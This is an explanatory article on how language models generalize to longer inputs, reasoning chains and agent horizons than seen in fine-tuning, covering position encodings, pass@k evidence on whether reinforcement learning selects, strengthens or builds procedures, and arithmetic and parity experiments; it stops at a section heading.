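# Length and horizon generalization in language models beyond the lengths seen in fine-tuning

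## Trained lengths and the ways a model can exceed them

Length generalization is the ability of a language model to solve instances of a task that are longer than any in its training data. For example, a model trained on sums of five-digit numbers has generalized in length if it can correctly add twenty-digit numbers. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) notes that success varies widely from task to task.

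The same question now comes up well outside arithmetic, with language models trained to reason in writing before they answer or to work as agents that run commands and read the results. These models sometimes solve problems with more steps than those in their fine-tuning data, reason for longer than their training allowed, or act for more turns than they did in training. Researchers disagree about what this shows about fine-tuning. It may have taught a new method or made an existing one more reliable, or the model may be making better use of abilities it already had.

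### Tokens, positions and written reasoning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every list with a weighted average of information from the tokens before it, a step called attention. The weights depend mainly on what the tokens are, so designers have to supply the tokens' positions separately. The original method adds a fixed pattern of numbers to each token according to its position. The usual choice today, rotary encoding (RoPE), rotates the lists that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. Other encodings use the distance between two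 tokens and treat all distances beyond a cap as the same. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gives a cap of 16 tokens for one such encoding.

A longer input contains positions that the network never processed in training. To reduce this problem, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo draw position values at random from a continuous range during training, so that a longer test input contains fewer unfamiliar ones (*Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, 2026). Other errors can remain, such as losing a carry digit in a long sum, even when the model handles the five-thousandth token well.

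Models can also write down intermediate steps before the answer, a method researchers call chain-of-thought. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt can be enough to make a model do this. Each written step becomes input for the next, so the model can spread a long calculation over many tokens instead of fitting it into one pass through its layers. To add twenty-digit numbers, for example, it might work column by column and write down each carry.

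### The stages of training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because its developers released the data and intermediate versions of the model for every stage of training. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining, a shorter stage, used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The developers then extended the model's context, the stretch of text it can process at once, to about 65,000 tokens. They needed long documents for this, and their collection of scientific papers included 4.5 million that were longer than 32,000 tokens. The model produced by these stages is called the base model.

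Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give those responses a higher probability, token by token. The responses can come from people, a stronger model, or the model itself. When they come from the model itself, the method is called rejection fine-tuning. Developers sample several answers to each problem, discard those that a checker finds wrong, and train the model on the rest. The company DeepSeek used this kind of filtering to gather about 600,000 reasoning examples for the model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

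In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model attempts a problem and a program scores the attempt, so training needs no example solutions to imitate. In DeepSeek's mathematics data, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Solutions to programming problems are checked with test cases. Most of the experiments on length use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to the same question, sixteen in DeepSeek's case. It then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all sixteen are wrong, they all score the same, and the correctness reward gives the model nothing to learn from that question.

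Rejection fine-tuning and GRPO can have different effects on a model even when they start from the same samples. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives the example of a correct answer that contains a harmless invalid step. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the whole answer, including the invalid step. GRPO also uses failed answers, and it makes a pattern less likely if it appears more often in a group's failures than in its successes.

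### Four quantities called length

Papers use "length" for at least four different things.

| Quantity | What it counts | A short and a long case |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | Tokens, digits or list items in the problem | Adding two 5-digit numbers; adding two 20-digit numbers |
| Composition depth | Elementary operations that the solver must chain | "Add 3, then double"; a chain of eight such operations |
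| Response length | Tokens the model writes before it finishes, reasoning included | A solution of 300 tokens; one of 30,000 |
| Step horizon | Successive actions or turns in one task | Fixing a bug with 5 commands; with 80 |

These often grow together and are easy to confuse. Finding a name in a 100,000-token document involves a very long input but almost no depth, while competition mathematics has short inputs and requires much more depth. The mathematics problems in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data average 122 tokens, while the mathematics examples in its supervised data, which include the written reasoning, average about 6,100.

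Composition depth needs the most care. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) complain that researchers often conflate learning to combine skills with handling longer problems. They studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Two solutions can have the same depth but different shapes. Their models mastered shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones, and at a fixed depth they stayed weak on expressions that lean to the right. The number of operations is therefore only a rough measure of difficulty.

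Response length also limits depth. Developers set a maximum number of tokens per response, or token budget, both in training and at test time. DeepSeek's training budget was 32,768 tokens for most of its first reinforcement learning run and 65,536 after that. A model that could otherwise complete a forty-step calculation will fail if its budget runs out at step thirty. Abdulsalam and colleagues designed their test so that the plain step-by-step solution to the harder problems exceeds a budget of 256 tokens, and the model must find a shorter one.

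### Beyond which trained length?

A trained length is the greatest length in one stated stage of training. Without the stage, "beyond the trained length" can mean almost anything.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic problems of two to five steps and then ran reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine. An eight-step problem therefore exceeds the trained length of supervised fine-tuning but is within that of reinforcement learning. They had no control over the model's pre-training, so they replaced the ordinary digits with arbitrary symbols to avoid the influence of any arithmetic it already knew.

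In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided that uncertainty by pre-training their own models on problems of 2–10 operations. They then ran reinforcement learning separately on four ranges, from 7–10 operations up to 17–20, and tested on problems of up to 20. An 18-operation problem is longer than any the model trained on 11–14 operations saw in either stage, but for the model trained on 17–20 it exceeds only the pre-training lengths.

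Few experiments control for all the lengths a model saw before fine-tuning. A commercial-scale model fine-tuned on five-digit sums might go on to add twenty-digit numbers. Those sums are longer than any in fine-tuning, but each takes up well under a hundred tokens, which is very short by pre-training standards, and the pre-training text may well have contained similar sums. The same problem arises with reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model's pre-training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The model had probably seen long worked solutions before reinforcement learning began.

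Context extension can train a model on scientific papers of 65,000 tokens without including a single calculation with forty dependent steps, so training on long documents does not cover every kind of length.

Some models are tested on inputs longer than any they were trained on. *TuringLLM* (2026) describes Turing-20B-A2B, which was pre-trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and then extended to 32,000 and 128,000. The paper also reports results at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens without further training. Fine-tuning on short examples can also weaken a model's existing ability to handle long inputs. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) had been extended to 256,000 tokens, but after supervised fine-tuning on short examples it scored 18.9% at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a benchmark of long-input tasks. A further round of fine-tuning on long examples raised the score to 59.5%.

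### Selection, strengthening and construction

A procedure is a repeatable way of computing an answer, with steps that work at more than one length. Column addition is a procedure, unlike a memorized table of sums. When post-training improves a model's results, researchers offer three explanations in terms of procedures.

Selection means that post-training makes the model use an existing procedure more often, or on the right problems. In the main experiment of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the fine-tuned model could work through a problem forwards or backwards and chose the direction at random. Reinforcement learning then taught it which direction suited which problem.

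Strengthening means that post-training makes the steps of an existing procedure more reliable without changing the procedure. For example, a model whose error rate on carries falls from one in ten to one in a hundred still adds the same way, but it gets far more long sums right.

Construction means that post-training produces a complete, usable procedure that the earlier model lacked, for example by combining steps it already knew. Abdulsalam and colleagues pre-trained a model to replace symbols one rule at a time, and during reinforcement learning it began to merge several replacements into one valid move.

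To tell these apart, researchers need to know what the model could do before post-training, which a single attempt per problem measures poorly. They therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the model solves once in fifty tries has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@128 of about 92%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

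*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this the standard argument for selection. Its reinforcement-learned models beat the base models with one sample per problem (k = 1). As k rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model could solve about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller example. Reinforcement learning had "fixed" 29 grade-school word problems that the base model got wrong when it always took its most likely next token, but the base model solved all 29 when given 64 samples per problem.

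With enough samples, some wrong arguments will reach the right number, and pass@k counts them as successes. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the base model could still solve, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. Failures are harder to interpret, because no success in k samples shows only that success is rare. The token budget also distorts comparisons, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) looked at problems on which models trained with reinforcement learning finished more often and scored higher than their starting models under a budget of about 4,000 tokens. The trained models scored 0.68 on these problems and the starting models 0.44, but with 64,000 tokens the starting models reached 0.80.

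Longer problems seemed like a way to settle whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or only selects solutions the base model can already produce. This is hard to tell on familiar mathematics, because the base model usually produces some correct solutions already and nobody knows what it saw in pre-training. A generator of synthetic problems can add operations one at a time, with the right answer known in advance, until the base model's pass@k falls almost to zero. The operations stay the same, so missing knowledge cannot explain the failure, and a memorized answer to a short problem will not solve a long one. If the model can solve the long problems after reinforcement learning, the training seems to have done more than select existing solutions, since the base model produced almost no correct ones.

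*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning can build new skills from ones a model already has. The model first learned individual functions that transform a string of text. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the output of another. Afterward it could also solve compositions of more than two functions, which were absent from its reinforcement learning data. Next-token training on the same data did not produce this generalization.

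Strengthening can produce a very similar result, though. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning only on single operations and tested on chains of two to five. They argue that more reliable steps are enough to make long chains achievable. They count completing these chains as a new capability because the base model almost never did so. By the definitions above it is strengthening, because the model has only become more likely to finish a procedure it already had.

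## What success at longer lengths can show about fine-tuning

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on sums of five-digit numbers, and it then adds twenty-digit numbers correctly. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so the model cannot have memorized the answers and must have a procedure for addition that works at both lengths. The developers taught it addition during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning must have built the procedure.

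Success on sums longer than those in fine-tuning is good evidence that the model has a general procedure for addition after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show when the model learned it. The model may have learned column addition in pre-training, and fine-tuning on short sums may only have gotten it to use that procedure. Column addition can work on numbers of any length, which is why people who learned it at school can add longer numbers than any in their textbook.

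One check is to test the model on the long sums before fine-tuning. If it fails where the fine-tuned model succeeds, fine-tuning has changed something. But that change could still be selection or strengthening, since simple arithmetic shows that either can have a very large effect.

### A procedure the base model rarely uses

A base model might have a procedure for some type of problem that gets each step right 99% of the time, but use it in only 5% of its samples and guess wrong in the rest. On a 20-step problem, the procedure succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the model scores about 4% overall. If fine-tuning makes the model use the procedure every time, its score rises to 82%, although each step is exactly as reliable as before. Fine-tuning on 3-step problems alone could cause this change, which would also raise the score on those problems from 5% to 97%.

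With 64 samples per problem, the base model's chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − 0.041)⁶⁴, or about 93%.

This assumes that the model picks the procedure at random each time. If it always used the procedure on one problem in twenty and never on the rest, its score would stay near 5% however many samples it produced. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a similar pair of models that both score 50% on a single try, but only one improves with more tries.

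### Steps that become more reliable

Even a very large number of samples from the base model can fail to reveal that fine-tuning strengthened a procedure the model already had. If a model always uses the right procedure and completes each step correctly with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Suppose fine-tuning raises p from 0.90 to 0.99. The model's chance of solving a 120-step problem then rises from about 0.0003% to about 30%. With 1,024 samples, the base model has about a 0.3% chance of solving the problem at least once, and it would need more than 200,000 samples for an even chance.

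The table compares two imaginary base models that fine-tuning turns into the same final model.

| Model | 5 steps | 20 steps | 120 steps | 120 steps, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, p = 0.99, procedure used in 5% of samples | 4.8% | 4.1% | 1.5% | Nearly 100% |
| Base model, p = 0.90, procedure always used | 59% | 12% | 0.0003% | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, p = 0.99, procedure always used | 95% | 82% | 30% | Nearly 100% |

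A pass@k near zero therefore does not prove that fine-tuning constructed anything. *h1* (2025), which trains models on chains of grade-school word problems, relies on the opposite inference that a trained model has learned new skills if it beats its base model even at high k. The second base model in the table is a counterexample to this inference if "new skill" means a new procedure.

The same formula gives a model's reach, the number of steps at which its success falls to a chosen rate s. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives H = ln s / ln p. For a success rate of 50%, reach is about 7 steps at p = 0.90, 69 at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, ln p is roughly −(1 − p), so reach at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. A tenfold cut in errors therefore makes reach about ten times longer, even though going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage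 point to a single-step score. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain how progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly.

These figures assume that each step has the same chance of being right regardless of earlier steps, and that a single error ruins the answer. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only for the calculation. In their experiments, step accuracy fell as the task went on. The model in *h1* solved 82.8% of single problems before reinforcement learning, which predicts 57% on chains of three, but it solved only 20% of those chains. Models may therefore be able to complete only much shorter tasks than the formula predicts. The warning about pass@k still holds, because it depends only on small gains per step multiplying over a long chain.

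### Base models that catch up

Nobody can directly observe how often a real model uses a procedure, so the main evidence for selection comes from repeated sampling. Yue and colleagues compared base models with their reinforcement-learned versions, using four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and six mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The base models caught up when the number of samples per problem was large. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

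One of their own training runs shows the trade-off. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 450 steps on olympiad-level problems. The share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. With repeated sampling, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23.

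At these sample sizes, guessing is a serious worry. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* reports a more extreme case, in which a base model allowed 8,192 tries scored 100% on a probability task with only 30 possible answers. To guard against guessing, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the curves behaved much the same on the 18 that remained. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems, as they had with the grade-school ones, and found sound reasoning for five of the six they could judge. The programming results are more convincing still, because a program that passes every test is nearly impossible to guess.

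Their other test is weaker. They measured the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model, which reflects how improbable the tokens are on average. The answers looked like ones the base model was already likely to write. But the test used only two problems, and an average over a thousand tokens can hide a few improbable tokens that decide the outcome.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that changing a few tokens can give a base model most of the gain from reinforcement learning. They generated answers with the base model but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of tokens. On a single try, the base model solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems, the mixture 18.4% and the trained model 19.3%.

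For contrast, Yue and colleagues tested a distilled model, one trained on the written solutions of a stronger model. It scored well above the base model at every k they tried, so their method can detect a wider range of solvable problems when training produces one.

If the base model catches up, construction is unlikely on those problems, but the gain could still come from either selection or strengthening. In the table above, the base model with 90% reliable steps would also catch up, solving almost every 20-step problem within 64 samples. Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, tried to distinguish selection from strengthening by grading plans and calculations separately. They sampled 64 solutions to each of 500 school mathematics problems, and another language model checked whether each solution contained the necessary steps and then whether it carried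 them out correctly. Even a model with half a billion parameters usually had a valid plan. GRPO mostly improved execution, which fits strengthening, and the trained model solved no test problem that it could not solve before training.

Yang has since extended the comparison to 20 released models that had learned to reason at length before reinforcement learning. On each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems, the score rose by at most 2.1 percentage points from solving problems where the starting model had finished all eight tries and got every one wrong. Where the starting models already had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from answering correctly more often.

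### When the base model has little to select

Yuan and colleagues reply that experiments like Yue's train and test models on tasks the base models could already solve, so reinforcement learning puts little pressure on the models to learn a new skill. Even if they do learn one, they argue, averaging over easy and hard problems can hide it. Yuan and colleagues call this the "reranking illusion". In their own string-transformation task, the gap between the trained and starting models shrank with more samples on compositions of one or two functions. On compositions of five, it grew from 4 percentage points with one sample to about 25 with 1,024.

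Other experiments have also found exceptions. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning widened the range of Zebra puzzles its models could solve. These logic puzzles probably appear less often in pre-training data than mathematics does. Its 32-billion-parameter model also scored higher than the base model on AIME at every k tested, so the base model does not always catch up even in mathematics.

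*AuXSpec* (2026) trains a model to write formal specifications for programs. With 256 samples per problem, the reinforcement-learned model solved 96.3% of problems, while the supervised model it started from solved 85.7%, fewer than the reinforcement-learned model solved with eight samples. The reinforcement-learned model solved 33 problems that the supervised model did not, and missed one that the supervised model solved. The gap was still narrowing as the reinforcement-learned model neared 100%, so more samples might have narrowed it further.

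*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports results for agents that use tools on questions where one fact leads to the next. With one try per question, the trained and base models solved similar shares (33% for the trained model and 36% for the base model). With 64 tries, the trained model solved more, because it had learned to solve a small set of problems that the base model almost never solved.

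Yuan's reply is a good objection to generalizing from mathematics benchmarks, especially about length, since those benchmarks do not vary the number of steps while holding everything else fixed. But strengthening would also produce a gap that widens with k when problems are long. At 120 steps, the fine-tuned model in the table leads the less reliable base model by 30 points with one sample and by more than 99 with sixteen. The widening gap therefore cannot rule out strengthening on its own. Yuan and colleagues do have some further evidence against it, since reinforcement learning on single functions made those steps more reliable but left accuracy on compositions of three or more near zero.

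### Combined procedures and the reach of their parts

Even when training does construct a new combination of skills, the ability to apply it at greater lengths may come from the old parts. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, prove a result that makes this precise for one way of combining models. They take a base model p_b and several specialists p₁ to p_k, and compute the probability of each next token y as

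p̂(y) ∝ p_b(y) · [p₁(y)/p_b(y)] · … · [p_k(y)/p_b(y)].

In the simplest example, the base model copies a string. One specialist copies it but changes every A to B, and another changes every C to D. When the next letter to process is an A, the C-specialist matches the base model, so its ratio is 1 and the A-specialist alone determines the output. The combined model makes both replacements, which neither specialist can do alone.

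The proof holds for strings of any length at which the specialists' tasks stay separate and each specialist still performs its own task. If the A-specialist starts missing letters after position 500, the combination will too. Kumar and colleagues call this result a "conditional transfer statement" and note that it does not show that any particular trained transformer generalizes to longer strings.

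This result comes from combining finished models without further training, so it applies to fine-tuning only by analogy. Still, it shows why success at depth eight after reinforcement learning at depth two may have two separate causes. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to feed one result into the next, and pre-training may have made each step reliable enough to repeat eight times.

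### Controls for a decisive experiment

To tell selection, strengthening and construction apart, an experiment needs the earlier model's accuracy at every length and many outputs sampled from that model. It also needs known pre-training data, an inspection of the steps the models use, and a comparison with simpler ways of changing the earlier model's behavior.

The three explanations predict different curves of accuracy against length. If a model uses a procedure in a fraction q of its samples and p is its accuracy on each step, its success rate at n steps is q·pⁿ. The logarithm, ln q + n ln p, is a straight line in n. Selection increases q, which raises the whole line, while strengthening increases p, which makes the line less steep. A model that cannot use the procedure as a whole might do well on single steps but fall almost to zero at two, far below what its single-step accuracy predicts.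 Real curves bend because step accuracy changes with length, so researchers have to measure success at many lengths instead of extrapolating from one.

Even large samples can miss very rare successes. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row on a problem, its true success rate is probably below 0.3%, but it could still be as low as the 0.0003% in the strengthening example. Both models need a generous token budget and problems whose answers are hard to guess. Researchers should also resample the problems that only the trained model appears able to solve. Yang examined 121 physics problems that only the trained model of a pair had solved in eight tries, although the starting model had finished its answer every time. With 56 more samples, the starting models solved 87 of them. Another 22 differences disappeared when Yang regenerated the answers, and nine were due to how the answer was written,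 which left three real differences in physics.

Researchers can control for pre-training data by pre-training a model themselves or, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues did, by disguising the arithmetic with arbitrary symbols. Without such a control, the claim that Zebra puzzles are rarer than mathematics in pre-training data is only a plausible estimate.

Inspection means finding the step that separates a correct solution from a wrong one and looking for it in the earlier model's samples. Yang used language models to do this on problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight tries and the trained model solved more often. The language models identified 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in the starting model's other samples. In 17 cases, the starting model's wrong answers also contained the step but failed to carry it through. This looks much more like strengthening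 an existing ability than constructing a new one, though the sample included only problems the starting model could already sometimes solve.

Finally, if a prompt or a different sampling method lets the earlier model succeed at the same lengths, fine-tuning did not have to create that ability. In Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), a base model matched reinforcement learning on single answers without any additional training. Their method raises the probability of each whole response to a power before sampling, so at a power of four, a response twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. When Zhang and colleagues tried it with a limit of 8,192 tokens, it helped on easier mathematics but gave no consistent gain on AIME. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as its reinforcement-learned version nearly always did, recovered 35% of the gain from training.

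Learning the required answer format can also make a gain look larger than it is. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, short training mostly taught the model this format. A further 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under a more lenient grading rule, so the conclusion also depends on how long the model is trained.

Rejection fine-tuning is a stricter comparison than prompting because, like reinforcement learning, it changes the model's weights and can use the same problems. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, rejection fine-tuning on compositions of two functions never exceeded 2.6% on compositions of three, while reinforcement learning on the same problems reached 27%.

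## Arithmetic and algorithmic tasks on longer inputs

To add two numbers column by column, a transformer has to find the two digits that belong to the same column, add them, include any carry from the column before, and stop after the last column. Adding the digits in a column does not get harder as the numbers get longer. Each column has two digits and either a carry or no carry, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases to learn, and two-digit sums include all of them.

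Transformers can have trouble finding the right digits to add when sums are longer than those in training. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sums of up to 10 digits and examined their mistakes on 11-digit sums. In these mistakes, the models often added digits from a neighboring column.

### How the digits get misaligned

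Suppose a model adds two n-digit numbers, with one token per digit and both numbers and their sum written ones digit first. Just before the model writes a digit of the sum, the matching digit of the second number is n tokens back and that of the first is 2n + 1 tokens back. Training on numbers of up to ten digits covers distances of up to 10 and 21, but adding eleven-digit numbers requires distances of 11 and 23. A model that looks back 10 tokens instead of 11 will read a digit from the next column.

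Zhou, Alon and colleagues wrote the matching digits side by side, so the models no longer had to find them in two separate numbers. The models then made the same kind of mistake in the answer, putting results in positions next to the correct ones.

Carries seem to matter less, since errors in the same study were about as common in columns without a carry as in columns with one. However, random sums rarely test long chains of carries. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so a carry has a one-in-ten-billion chance of passing through ten given columns in a row. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, therefore tested sums with the longest possible chains, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. On these sums, the order in which the model wrote the digits made a large difference.

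Models that learn to write an end token often write it too early on long problems. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested for this on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones. They padded short and long problems to the same total length, so that neither the end of the answer nor the distance to the relevant bit was new to the model. The padding helped, but the models still did badly on longer strings. They concluded that the main problem was the other bits in the input, which drew attention away from the one the model needed.

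### Formats and encodings that extend addition

Writing the answer in reverse makes carries easier to compute. In 381 + 619, the first digit of 1000 depends on a carry through every column, so a model that writes from left to right has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything. A model that starts with the ones digit needs only the current column and the carry from the previous one. It can recover that carry from the text so far, because a column carries if its two digits add up to at least 10, or if they add up to 9 and the answer digit is 0.

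Index hints label each column to help the model find the digits, which reversal does not help with. With hints, 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7, and the reversed answer is b1a9. After writing the label b, the model can find the two earlier b's and read the digits that follow them. Transformers easily learn this kind of lookup through induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and read what came next.

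Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found that, without hints, their models did no better than chance on sums at least five digits longer than those in training. With hints and reversed answers, most models trained on sums of up to just over 40 digits solved 50-digit sums perfectly, even with the longest carry chains. Models that wrote the answer in the usual order failed on those chains until the training data included many long carry chains.

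Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained a model to add numbers of 1 to 40 digits, and it generalized to 100 digits. They used a position encoding called FIRE, whose main input is a ratio comparing the distance between two tokens with the current position in the text. This ratio stays between 0 and 1 at any length. During training, they also drew positions at random from a range longer than the training inputs.

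In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) put the column labels into the position encoding by giving the digits of a column the same position number. They write 653 + 49 = 702 as 653+049=2070, adding zeros to equalize the lengths and reversing the answer. If the numbering starts at 6, the digits of 653 and 049 both get positions 6, 7 and 8, and the answer digits 2, 0, 7 and 0 get 8, 7, 6 and 5. The ones digits 3, 9 and 2 therefore all have position 8. The equals sign has position 9, so at every step, for any number of columns, the model can look for the digits whose position is one lower than that of the current token.

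Cho and colleagues trained models to add numbers using position coupling. They count a length as reached if the median run gets more than 95% of sums entirely right. Models trained on 1–10 digits reached 70 digits, those trained on 1–20 reached 135, and those trained on 1–30 reached 200, the longest length tested for these models. Models trained on 1–160 digits reached 500.

Position coupling and index hints both start the numbering or labeling at a random point during training, so across many short sums the model practices with every position or label that it will meet in a long one. It still has to generalize to single problems with more columns than those in training.

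Scratchpads, which are intermediate steps written in a fixed format, help when a model has to track something the input does not show. For parity, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues labeled the bits and trained models to write the label of each 1, followed by a plus sign if the count of 1s so far was even and a minus sign if it was odd. All the models trained on strings of up to 40 bits solved 50-bit strings perfectly. But the wrong scratchpad can reduce accuracy. When the task was to find the most common symbol in a list, models that wrote out intermediate steps did worse on longer lists than models that answered directly.

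| Method | Trained length | Longer length reached | Basis of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed answer and index hints (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues) | Slightly more than 40 digits | 50 digits | Most runs perfect |
| The same with FIRE and random positions (Zhou, Alon and colleagues) | 1–40 digits | 100 digits, over 98% correct | Best of 10 runs |
| Position coupling (Cho and colleagues) | 1–30 digits | 200 digits, over 95% correct | Median of 8 runs |
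| Parity scratchpad with labels (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues) | Up to 40 bits | 50 bits | All runs perfect |

Looped transformers run the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation on longer problems without writing more text. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) matches the number of passes through the layers to the length of the problem and reports better results on longer inputs than its baselines. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains models to decide when to stop looping, using binary sums of fewer than 20 digits for training and 20 to 60 digits for testing. Extra passes alone do not solve the alignment problem. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) compares six architectures. All six predicted every answer token correctly on sums of 1–8 digits, but accuracy fell on longer numbers.

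### What remains after the layout is fixed

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, repaired a very small model one fault at a time to see what would fail next. The model, a one-layer transformer, was trained on all 10,000 two-digit sums, which covered all 200 column cases (every pair of digits, with and without an incoming carry). It got 92% of these sums right, but fewer than one in a thousand when the same sums were written with an extra leading zero, as in 049+007=0056 instead of 49+07=056.

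Four alternative treatments of position, including a simplified form of coupling, barely changed this. Including the longer layout in training raised accuracy on that layout to 44%, but the model still failed on genuine three-digit sums. In two-digit sums, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if there is a carry and 0 otherwise, and the model kept using that position as a carry marker. Training examples designed to correct this raised accuracy on three kinds of three-digit sums from less than 1% to between 2.5% and 4.5%.

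The model then often got the upper digits right but attached the wrong lower digits. Training it on examples of combining upper and lower digits brought accuracy to 54–70%, compared with 31–42% for the same amount of other data. Most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit. In a larger, two-layer model, a final set of examples raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%. These repairs all added training data, so they show what the model had not learned from two-digit sums and are not cases of length generalization from them.

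Shintani's coupled model was trained on only one length, while Cho and colleagues trained on many, which may explain why coupling did worse for Shintani. Variety of length probably matters a great deal. When Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained models to count from one number to another, the models generalized to twice the trained length if training included all the shorter lengths, and not at all if every training sequence had the same length.

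### Fine-tuning that failed at every size

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA models, Google language models pretrained on ordinary text, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters. They trained the models on parity strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. They also used short programs that set variables to true or false, with 3 to 8 operations in training and up to 19 in testing. The models were almost perfect at the trained lengths, but accuracy fell quickly beyond them. The largest model failed in much the same way as the smallest.

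In one variation, all the strings had 30 bits, but the training strings contained 10 to 20 ones and the test strings 1 to 30. Accuracy was perfect within the trained range and no better than chance outside it, even though the length had not changed. Anil and colleagues suggest that the models counted the ones all at once and then turned the count into an answer. A model that did this would have learned answers only for counts from 10 to 20.

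Models fine-tuned on scratchpads still made mistakes on longer strings, even in the first few steps, which should have been as easy as in a short problem. They were reading the wrong part of the input, as the addition models did. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues succeeded on the same task with a scratchpad that labelled each bit, but they used small models trained from scratch.

Scratchpads in the prompt worked much better. Anil and colleagues described parity as a series of coin flips and gave a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model a few worked examples of about four flips each, without fine-tuning it. The model could then write out the steps for up to 20 flips with accuracy well above chance. Fine-tuning on scratchpads without examples in the prompt improved results on short problems, but the fine-tuned model did worse than the original on the longest ones. Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt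 improved results on both the short and the longest problems.

A model may be able to carry out a procedure at lengths where its fine-tuned version fails. The pre-trained model could track the coin through 20 flips when the prompt included worked examples, but fine-tuning on short problems selected a different procedure that worked less well at that length. The worked examples laid out the steps, however, so the model may have been able to do each step reliably and repeat a pattern without having a complete procedure that it would use unprompted.

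The benefit of adding examples to the prompts during fine-tuning also depended on what the model could do beforehand. The examples made little difference on variable assignment or on parity in an artificial notation, both of which the pre-trained model handled badly. Anil and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had to teach a new skill in these cases, and that the skill it taught only worked on short problems.

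### Matching stored fragments

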